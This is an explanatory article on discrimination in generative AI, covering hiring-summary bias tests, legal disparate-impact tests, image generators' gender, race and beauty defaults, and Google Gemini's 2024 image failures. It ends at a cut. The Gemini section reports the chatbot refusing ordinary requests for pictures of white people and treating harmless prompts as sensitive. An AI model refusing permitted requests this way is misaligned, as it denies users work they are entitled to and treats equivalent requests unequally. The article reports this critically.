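# Algorithmic discrimination in generative AI and its conflict with community values

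## What counts as discrimination by a generative system, and whose values are at stake

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats or portrays people worse because of a group trait such as race, gender, dialect or sexuality. It also occurs when a system does not use the trait but still burdens one group more than others. Generative AI learns from very large collections of text, images, audio or video and produces new material of the same kind. People now use it to write job adverts, summarise applications, illustrate articles and moderate forums. Lenders and employers were sorting people with statistical models long before that. Most of the law and much of the vocabulary of algorithmic discrimination come from that earlier period and fit generative systems imperfectly.

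### Classifiers and generators

A classifier takes a loan application or a photograph of a face and returns one of a few labels, such as approve or reject, so a fairness check can start by counting the labels each group receives. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that these labels often correspond directly to decisions about who gets the job or the loan, so existing discrimination law applies to them fairly easily. A generator returns a paragraph or a picture, and the same request can produce a different answer each time because the software chooses partly at random among likely continuations. Users can also continue a conversation over many turns, and some can change the settings that control the randomness.

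In a small demonstration, Zollo and colleagues had a language model write 250 résumés for a social worker's job. They made four versions of each, differing only in the name and email address, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small models summarised the résumés, and another model acted as the hiring manager, deciding from each summary whether to offer an interview. All five looked fair on ROUGE, a standard score that measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, because each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. Yet when the hiring manager read summaries from the top-scoring model, Llama-2-7B, it picked white applicants at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones.

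The gap shrank markedly when the researchers withheld the names from the summariser and added them afterwards, which indicates that most of it came from the summaries. In one pair, from a different model, "John Harris" got a longer and warmer write-up than "Diego Hernandez" for the same career, and only Harris got the interview. No human manager took part, and Zollo and colleagues do not present the 5% as an estimate of real hiring. They do establish that a tool can influence a decision it does not make, and that a seemingly sound fairness test can miss this influence.

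Testing is unreliable in other ways too. In a second experiment, the same team had seven models write hostile questions about women, using a thousand question templates each, and put them to four chatbots. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B gave the most toxic replies, but a tester who used only Mistral-7B to write the questions would have ranked Llama3-8B the fairest of the four. In a third experiment, one model looked less discriminatory than a smaller model from the same family when each got a single question, but more discriminatory when the question came in the middle of a conversation. The rankings themselves are unimportant because these models are small and now old, but the experiments show how much results can depend on the tester's choices.

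A classifier's error puts a person in the wrong category. A generative system's statements, however, serve as testimony, explanation and interpretation, as Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) observe in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They can give readers a false idea of who becomes a surgeon or how a minority lives, and this can do harm even when it leads to no decision about anyone.

### Two kinds of harm

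Allocative harm means that a group gets less of something that matters, as when a screening tool sends fewer Black applicants than equally qualified white ones to interview. Representational harm means that a system's output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group, as when an image generator draws nearly every doctor as a man. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces both terms to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Its examples of representational harm come from search engines, one of which returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

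Of the two, representational harm is much the harder to pin down. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, tried to give its three usual varieties exact definitions:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike, and unlike everyone else, and makes some characteristic a mark of truly belonging. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine". Flattering generalisations count as well.
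- Demeaning language sets a group apart and lowers it, without turning the characteristic into a test of membership.
- Erasure flattens differences that matter to people, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

Corvi and colleagues distinguish an output from its effect. An output does representational harm when it helps to entrench an unfair social hierarchy, and allocative harm when it distributes money, status or opportunity according to such a hierarchy. On their account, intent is irrelevant because a language model has none, and the meaning of an output lies in what human readers take from it. The scheme is clear but hard to apply, because researchers can fairly easily count stereotyped sentences in a thousand outputs but can rarely observe a hierarchy becoming entrenched.

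Representational and allocative harms often come from the same fault. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a model with a skewed association between gender and leadership, which makes women less visible in prestigious roles and can contribute to unfair hiring. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often contributing to allocative harm, but also as damaging in itself. Some researchers add quality-of-service harm, which *Back to the Communities* (2025) explains as a system working well for one group and poorly for others, who must work harder to get the same use from it. For example, a voice assistant might make speakers of one dialect repeat themselves.

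### The legal tests and the four-fifths rule

The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids unjustified unequal treatment. An example is an employer telling a chatbot to score women lower. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more, as when a screening tool marks down every career break and so rejects more mothers than fathers. Under US law, as Zollo and colleagues describe it, a business need can justify some disparate impact, but the employer must give up the tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need.

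Lawyers have often taken the ban on disparate treatment to mean that an algorithm must not use race or sex as an input. That rule is workable for a credit model with forty columns of data, but it is a poor fit for a language model that processes a whole résumé, where first names, women's colleges and church groups can indicate race or sex.

Disparate impact at least lends itself to arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and the impact ratio, as New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* define it for automated hiring tools, divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool advances 40 of the women and 60 of the men:

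impact ratio = (40 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

People usually compare this ratio with a threshold of 0.8, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American workplace discrimination law. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. The women's ratio of 0.67 is below the threshold. It would have been exactly 0.8 if 48 women had advanced instead of 40.

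The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean nothing when the numbers are small. Selection rates of 4 in 10 and 6 in 10 give a ratio of 0.67, but chance often produces gaps that large in such small groups. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, which can easily happen when a large employer screens tens of thousands of people. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. Rates of 2% and 3% give 0.67 as well, though they differ by one percentage point rather than twenty.

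The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has also moved to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and National Law Review described a timetable under which final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, warned employers that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. The rule's arithmetic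 and New York City's definition do not depend on the guidelines either.

None of this applies to generated images, because an image generator doesn't select applicants and so has no selection rate. The summariser in the résumé experiment had no selection rate either until someone acted on its summaries.

### Where bias enters

Bias can enter a generative product at several points, from data collection to the output users see. Much of the training data comes from the web, and Kay and colleagues argue that models trained on it reproduce its prejudices and the voices that dominate online while losing others. Before training, developers filter the data to remove spam, pornography and abuse. A crude filter that drops every page containing a blocklisted word will also drop pages where gay people write about their own lives. Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training,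 to make it helpful, safe and pleasing to the people who rate its answers. If those raters consider a dialect uneducated, the model can learn the same bias.

The remaining points lie outside the trained model. A system prompt contains a company's standing instructions to the model, which users usually do not see. One line about tone or which sources to trust can change how the model handles a whole subject. With prompt rewriting, software alters the user's request before it reaches the generator, for example by adding details the user never asked for about the people in a picture. Output filters block or replace finished material, and a filter that looks only for forbidden words cannot distinguish an insult from a quotation of it. The last point is the interface. Designers choose whether a machine-written summary appears by default, where it sits on the page and whether anyone can switch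 it off. These choices determine how many people a biased output reaches and who has a say in that.

Responsibility for these points is divided between the developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who uses it in a product or an office, though some companies are both. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues stress how a flaw in a model becomes more serious when the model is deployed. For example, speech recognition models make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If such a model is used to transcribe court hearings, the errors can enter the official record, where they may affect a judgment. They argue more broadly that fairness depends on context, which the maker of a general-purpose model does not know. They therefore want model suppliers to disclose who is using their models, and deployers,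 who are closer to the users, to test them rigorously. That seems right about who has the relevant knowledge, but it leaves much of the work to deployers who may have neither the skill nor much desire to look for problems.

### Two senses of community

"Community" can mean people who share a trait, such as Black Americans, deaf people, or speakers of a dialect. Few of them chose to belong, no membership list exists, and nobody can speak for all of them. The word can also mean people who share a space with rules. Subreddits, the topic forums on Reddit, have volunteer moderators and their own posted rules. Wikipedia's volunteer editors write their own policies and argue out disputes on public pages. Community norms are the written rules and unwritten expectations that govern such a group's speech and work.

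People who share a trait have a claim to equal treatment, whereas members of an online community have a claim to run their own space, at least within the limits that the site's owner sets. Corvi and colleagues draw a similar line when they separate hierarchies of race, gender or religion from those that involve interest groups, sports teams or universities. They do not count harm to groups of the second kind as a matter of fairness, partly because people tend to join them by choice and have not suffered the same history of exclusion. By that reasoning, a company that posts machine-written text in a forum whose members have banned it overrides their rule but does not discriminate against anyone.

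Discrimination and conflict with community values often overlap, because the people treated unequally are also the community whose norms are ignored. For example, gay men on a forum may use a word among themselves that would be a slur coming from a stranger. The forum's norms allow the word, and its members know what it means there. A filter that uses one list of forbidden words across the whole platform applies the same rule to everyone, but it will delete far more of these men's posts than of anyone else's. The unequal treatment happens because the system ignores the forum's norm, and the company could have avoided it by asking the moderators.

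Deferring to a community does not guarantee equal treatment, though, because its norms can themselves exclude people. An encyclopedia that admits only people whom established publications have written about will have few biographies of people from groups those publications overlooked. The editors have a decent reason for the rule, since they cannot check claims without published sources. A forum that removes posts for "bad English" may also have a reason, but it still shuts out people who write as they speak at home. A moderation model trained on that forum's past removals will shut out the same people faster than the volunteers did, with the members' full approval.

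## Who image generators depict when the prompt names no group

A request for "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age, skin colour or looks, but the picture has to show all of them. A text-to-image model's default is the kind of person it usually produces when the prompt leaves these details out. Since an image generator has no selection rate, researchers measure defaults by generating many pictures, labelling the people in them and comparing the counts with a benchmark. Researchers agree fairly well on the counts but much less on which benchmark to use.

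### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, starts each picture from random noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the model uses those numbers to guide it as it removes the noise step by step, until a picture remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a single prompt can yield many people. The prompt rules out some of them, and what the model learned from its training data largely determines which of the others appear.

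That training data consists of pictures paired with captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion pictures from the web. Its captions are the short descriptions that web pages attach to their images, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

People who write captions tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled LAION pictures of mechanics and found an explicit gender word in the captions of 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. Pictures whose captions say "mechanic" without a gender word are therefore even more likely to show men than the sampled pictures as a whole. The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" also has no gender word, so it resembles captions that usually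 accompany pictures of men.

### Filtering and scoring the training pictures

The filters that developers apply to training data can change the mix of people in it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the data before training DALL-E 2. It tested the filter by comparing two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one trained on all the data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

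The likely cause was that the filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its own classifiers might be biased. The filter removed roughly 5% of the whole collection, and most of those pictures broke no rule, because OpenAI had set it to catch as many violations as possible even if that meant more false alarms.

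The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its toy example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photos show cats, and counting every dog photo twice restores the balance. For the real data, a second classifier estimated the probability *p* that a given picture came from the unfiltered collection, and the picture's weight was:

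weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A picture with *p* = 0.8 thus counted four times. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their unfiltered levels. This undid only the filter's effect, since the unfiltered model also depicted chief executives mostly as men. For the next version, OpenAI loosened the filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

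Developers also select pictures for beauty. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that scores pictures for aesthetic quality, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that scored above a cutoff. Taylor and colleagues compared the 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a set that researchers often use for further training. The top set had more captions mentioning women than chance would predict, and fewer mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. In that set, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 contained "gay", nine contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

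But captions record only what somebody thought worth writing down. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions seldom label white people as white. The same problem probably applies to men, so the low count for men does not show that men disappeared from the pictures. The scores for photographs of the Metropolitan Museum's collection show more clearly how the predictor's ratings are skewed. None of the 6,191 pictures of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored 6.5 or higher, while 35 of the 2,289 pictures of European paintings did. Most of the ratings behind the predictor came from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

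### Tuning towards what people like

In post-training, developers often collect people's choices between pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores to steer the generator towards pictures that people prefer. Those choices can favour attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were photographs. Between two photographs, which should barely differ in image quality, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about fidelity and quality.

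Reward models reproduce this preference. In four of the five that Mannering and colleagues tested, attractiveness tracked the score more closely than any other facial attribute did. After the researchers tuned two generators on such scores, both produced faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female. Optimising for a reward score can even override the prompt. One generator's pictures for "a photo of an unattractive face" averaged 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1, but they averaged 0.87 after the researchers optimised them for such a score.

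Raising an image's score from a reward model can also change the race of the person depicted. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for starting noise from which a generator would draw, for example, an Asian woman in response to the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then kept the prompt fixed and altered the noise in small steps to raise the score. This turned 89.2% of the non-White people White with the reward model HPS, and 76.1% with ImageReward. The great majority of people who started out White stayed White. When the researchers altered the noise to lower the score instead, non-White people kept their race much more often.

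This experiment changed the starting noise and left the generators as they were, so it shows how optimising for the scores shifts the images, not what any finished product does. The race labels are also imperfect, because software assigned them by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had stated their race. The evidence on gender conflicts, since optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of the depicted women into men, whereas Mannering and colleagues' tuning made faces more female. They used different reward models, and portraits rather than people at work, which may explain the difference. Job stereotypes play a part, because Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the scores for men and women in an occupation tended to follow the occupation's sex ratio in the United States.

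Commercial products may also rewrite prompts. Outsiders see only the combined result and can rarely tell which stage produced it.

### What the defaults look like

Two 2023 papers established the basic findings. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and found that men and white people dominated the pictures. Bianchi and colleagues found that pictures of occupations amplified existing gender and racial disparities, and that explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype helped only a little. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

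In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion to see whether later versions had improved. They generated 8,000 pictures from prompts that combined 20 occupations with five gender-neutral phrasings. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The figure was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for SD 3 Medium. Even in ten occupations chosen because women mostly hold them, such as librarian and social worker, 57.6% of the people were labelled as men. White people made up 56.7% of the pictures from the oldest model and 62.0% from the newest.

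One author checked a sample of 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48. This is a small check, but enough for gaps of this size. The wording of the prompt mattered more in the newer models. For a given job, the standard deviation of the male share across the five phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in SD 3 Medium.

Commercial systems can have stronger defaults, and opposite ones. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", running each prompt 400 times on each model. Women made up 93.7% of the people Gemini depicted, while men made up 70.6% of those GPT depicted. Both sets were about 96% white, and the labelling software classified no one as Black in Gemini's 1,600 attempts. The average apparent age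 was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

GPT's male default depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, but "someone" produced 72.5% women. Balestri speculates that Gemini's female skew might be an overcorrection for male-dominated training data, which is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. DeepFace assigned the labels here too, so they reflect how software classified synthetic faces. Both companies have since released newer image models.

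### Beauty and race across 27 generators

A prompt can name a group, as in "a Nigerian woman", and still not specify how attractive the person should be. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examines how 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026 fill in that detail. Most prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with "female" or "male" and one of eight jobs, and none mentioned looks. Each system drew every combination five times. Together with images from prompts that left out one of the three terms, the set contained 51,300 faces, which the researchers compared with 89,435 faces from photographs of real people.

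Three automated measures scored every face. The two main ones, SCUT and MEBeauty, are named after the sets of rated faces used to train them. The third, SwinFace, labels celebrity photos with attributes such as "attractive" and served as a rougher check. On both main measures, 24 of the 27 systems produced faces that scored higher than the photographs. The average difference was 1.23 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on SwinFace.

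Faces from "White" prompts ranked first on SCUT and those from "Korean" prompts ranked first on MEBeauty, but Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last. On both main measures, White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in every generator. The table gives the average gaps in points on each measure's own scale, so its rows cannot be compared with each other.

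| Measure | White–Black gap, generated faces | White–Nigerian gap, generated faces | White–Black gap, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| MEBeauty | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| SwinFace | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The last column addresses the possibility that the measures themselves might be biased towards White faces. They do score White people somewhat higher in real photographs, but the gap among generated faces is about two to six times as large. Alvero and colleagues also found that generated White faces scored higher than photographs of White people by a wider margin than generated Black faces did over photographs of Black people. A constant bias in the measures cannot explain that difference, but it could arise if the measures respond more strongly to the same improvement in a White face. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, hair, make-up and dozens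 of other features left 77% of the White–Black gap on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty.

People agreed that generated faces look better than real ones. In a separate study, 550 American adults rated 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. But human and automated ratings disagree about whether newer models have toned this down:

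| System | Automated advantage over photographs (standard deviations) | Human advantage over photographs (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

Midjourney's faces became more ordinary with each release according to automated scores, whereas human raters found them more attractive. The advantage of OpenAI's faces over photographs nearly halved in the automated scores but barely changed in the human ratings. Faces from two Google systems and one xAI system had no advantage in the average automated score, yet people still preferred them to photographs. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though they did not test this.

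The human ratings are more trustworthy on this point. SCUT, the primary measure, correlated with them at only 0.48, just below the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance. This shortfall is also a reason for some caution about the exact size of the racial gaps, but nothing suggests that newer models have closed them. In the FLUX family, the White–Black gap on SCUT grew from 0.50 in a 2024 model to 1.09 in FLUX.2, released in 2025.

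### From pictures to hiring decisions

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces affect how people judge real applicants. They recruited 570 American adults to assess candidates for a customer-service job. After four warm-up candidates, each participant saw eight profiles with photographs of real people, lightly retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces. Interspersed with these eight, every participant also saw the same twelve test candidates, all with real photographs.

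Participants who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the test candidates to interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the test candidates about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 lower on trustworthiness, on scales of 1 to 7. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The profiles with AI faces scored slightly higher on both ratings than those with real faces, so a general dislike of synthetic pictures probably doesn't explain the effect.

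The experiment deliberately used eight of the most attractive AI faces from the rating study. They averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces, so ordinary AI faces might have a weaker effect or none. The retouching was too mild to show whether attractiveness or some other quality of synthetic faces caused the penalty. The two sets of faces also had different ethnic mixes. The penalty applied to real candidates in general, and the study does not establish that it was larger for Black applicants. The study does provide experimental evidence that pictures can affect who gets an interview even when they show none of the applicants.

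### Do the models amplify bias?

Researchers often say that image generators amplify bias, meaning that their pictures are more lopsided than the data they learned from. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training data is public. For each of 62 occupations they compared the percentage of women in generated and training pictures:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

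For example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption, but in only 10% of the generated ones. The training share is 25 points from an even split and the generated share is 40 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points. The average across all the occupations was 12.57 points.

The prompts contained no gender words, but 59.5% of the captions did. Among engineer pictures whose captions don't mention gender, women make up 10%, the same share as in the generated pictures, so there is no amplification. Captions also differ from prompts in meaning. "President" in a caption might refer to the head of a basketball club, whereas the model generates national leaders for "a photo of the face of a president".

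Seshadri and colleagues corrected for these mismatches separately and then together. Dropping captions with gender words cut average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Choosing the captions most similar to the prompts cut it to 6.76, and doing both cut it to 4.35. When they used the training captions as prompts, only 0.68 points remained. That last figure understates the problem, because many captions state the person's gender and the model follows them. Among captions that do not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

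The argument holds up well for these models. Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short, vague prompts with detailed captions. But the output is no fairer for users, who type short, vague prompts and get engineers who are 90% men, although a quarter of the engineers in the training data are women. The method also excludes occupations in which the majority gender flips between training data and output, so it could not detect this change in a model trained on images of mostly female librarians that generated mostly male ones.

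### The workforce, the training data or equal shares

Seshadri and colleagues compared pictures with training data because they wanted to know what the model adds. Companies rarely publish that data any more, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on most commercial products. The usual substitutes are workforce statistics and an even split, and they can give different verdicts on the same pictures. Gupta and Brown report both for Stable Diffusion:

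| Model | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce (percentage points) | Average distance from an even split (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 20.4 | 29.1 |

SD 3 Medium clearly comes closest of the four models to the gender balance of the workforce, but it is slightly further from an even split than SD 1.5. A model can move closer to the workforce by drawing more women as receptionists and still draw nearly all pilots as men, as SD 3 Medium does.

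Workforce figures also depend on the country. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators, including SD 3 Medium, with German employment statistics and found no amplification of gender bias. Gupta and Brown compared SD 3 Medium with American figures and found that it underrepresented women by 20 percentage points on average. The studies also differ in that *BAFIS* compared broad sectors rather than single jobs, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a sector. Even a single job title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown's figure of 46% women among "cleaners" averages janitors, who are about 29% women, with housekeepers, who are about 89%.

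Images that match the workforce also reproduce whatever exclusion shaped it, which is a reason to prefer equal shares in a school poster about careers. Equal shares are simple to define for two sexes, but for race they depend on how many categories the researcher uses. Klassert and colleagues report four (White, Black, Asian and Indian), so each group's equal share would be 25%, which matches neither Germany nor the United States. Comparing images with the workforce is better for testing a claim that they misinform people about who does a job today, while comparing them with the training data is better for finding out which stage of development to repair.

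Some results are bad by more than one of these standards. Women make up 48% of American scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists that the four Stable Diffusion models drew, far below both their share of the workforce and an equal share. When Klassert and colleagues prompted SD 3 Medium in English, 68% of the faces it drew were white, compared with 97% when they prompted it in German.

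## How Google Gemini's correction for bias went wrong in 2024

Google tried to make its image generator depict a wider range of people than such tools do by default, but the attempt failed publicly in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot drew Nazi German soldiers as Black and Asian people and refused requests for pictures of white people. Google then disabled all image generation of people and didn't restore it for free users for about a year.

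### The launch, the pictures and the pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on February 1, 2024, according to Google's *Release notes*, and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Within three weeks, users of the social network X were posting its historically inaccurate pictures. The prompt "photo of a German soldier 1943" could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, as The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reported. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) listed Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples generated for users who had asked for straight ones.

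According to *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024), Gemini also refused equivalent requests for images of only white people. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) describes a user who made a game of trying to get a picture of a "Caucasian male" and had not yet succeeded.

Most of this evidence consisted of screenshots. AP reported in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* that it could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known pictures. In AP's own tests, Gemini refused requests on other subjects, including the Arab Spring and the George Floyd protests. But Google did not dispute the complaints. On February 21 it conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark", and the next day it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of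 people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on February 23, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described two errors. Google had tuned the image feature, which ran on its Imagen 2 model, to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any particular group.

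The refusals are more clearly discriminatory than the images of soldiers. A chatbot that draws "a Black teacher" on request but not "a white veterinarian" treats equivalent requests differently because of race. The images are an unusual representational failure because they give a false idea of who fought for a racist regime.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected Gemini to resume generating pictures of people within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google took six months to announce the feature's return. In late August, its *New in Gemini* said that a new model, Imagen 3, would generate pictures of people for paying users, starting in English. Google still excluded pictures of minors and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Gemini Advanced subscribers got the feature on October 9, according to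 the release notes. In early 2025, Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that it had begun to work on some free accounts.

Google credited technical improvements and better testing but did not describe them. The later Gemini image model that Balestri tested drew almost only white people when the prompt was vague.

### How prompt rewriting works

Users widely assumed that Gemini had been rewriting their prompts. The Decoder wrote only that Google "appears" to do this, but Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated it as fact and advertised a podcast interview with Hassabis as explaining why. Rewriting is therefore the most likely mechanism. But Raghavan mentioned only "tuning" in his account, which could also mean extra training, and he did not quote any instruction.

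Software that rewrites prompts for diversity checks whether a request involves a person whose race or gender the user has not stated, and adds those details if so. Suppose the standing instruction is "where the user names no race or gender, add one, and vary it from picture to picture". This wording is invented, but it shows the problem:

| User's request | What the generator might receive | Effect |
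|---|---|---|
| a doctor | a doctor, a South Asian woman | Counteracts a default of white men |
| a German soldier in 1943 | a German soldier in 1943, a South Asian woman | Misrepresents the German army |

Neither request mentions race or gender, so the instruction applies to both. But in the second, an informed reader can infer roughly what the soldier looked like from the date and the army. The software should check whether the request as a whole implies race or gender, not just whether it names them.

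OpenAI probably used a crude version of this method in 2022. That July, its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a "system level" technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's evaluation, the technique made users 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This measure did not test whether diversity suited the prompt, so it would also have counted diverse pictures of the German army in 1943 as a success.

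The announcement didn't explain the technique. In NBC News' *No quick fix*, a user named Woolf described a rumour that the software randomly added "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian", to prompts. Some pictures also contained lettering that nobody had asked for, which fits the rumour but does not prove it. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said in a report collected by the AI Incident Database that coherent text rarely appears in a picture unless it was in the prompt.

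OpenAI documented the practice for DALL-E 3 in October 2023. The people pictured in an early trial had been mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions when it rewrote a request. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes the user had left empty.

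OpenAI also tested how well different set-ups followed its rewriting guidelines. Tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, on a scale that is useful only for comparing the set-ups. Adding a second rewriting step by a specially trained language model raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with tuned instructions alone, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience.

### The cost in historical accuracy

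Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how adding a diversity instruction affects pictures of historical events in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 records of groups who took part in such events, using a language model to extract the races or genders involved from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then had DALL-E 3 draw each group with and without the instruction, and used software to label the faces. The table shows the results for race with one of the two instruction wordings they tried.

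| Instruction to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy on the dominant race | Accuracy on which races appear | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Show diverse racial groups | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The accuracy score is the share of seven racial categories that a picture gets right. A picture with the wrong dominant race still gets five of the seven right and scores 71%, so the fall from 77.4% to 72.3% is worse than it looks. DALL-E 3 also drew more racial groups than the historical record supports even without being asked for diversity, although mislabelled faces may account for part of that. With either wording, the version that used Wikipedia to look up who was actually there was more accurate than DALL-E 3 with no instruction.

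### Other ways to change who appears

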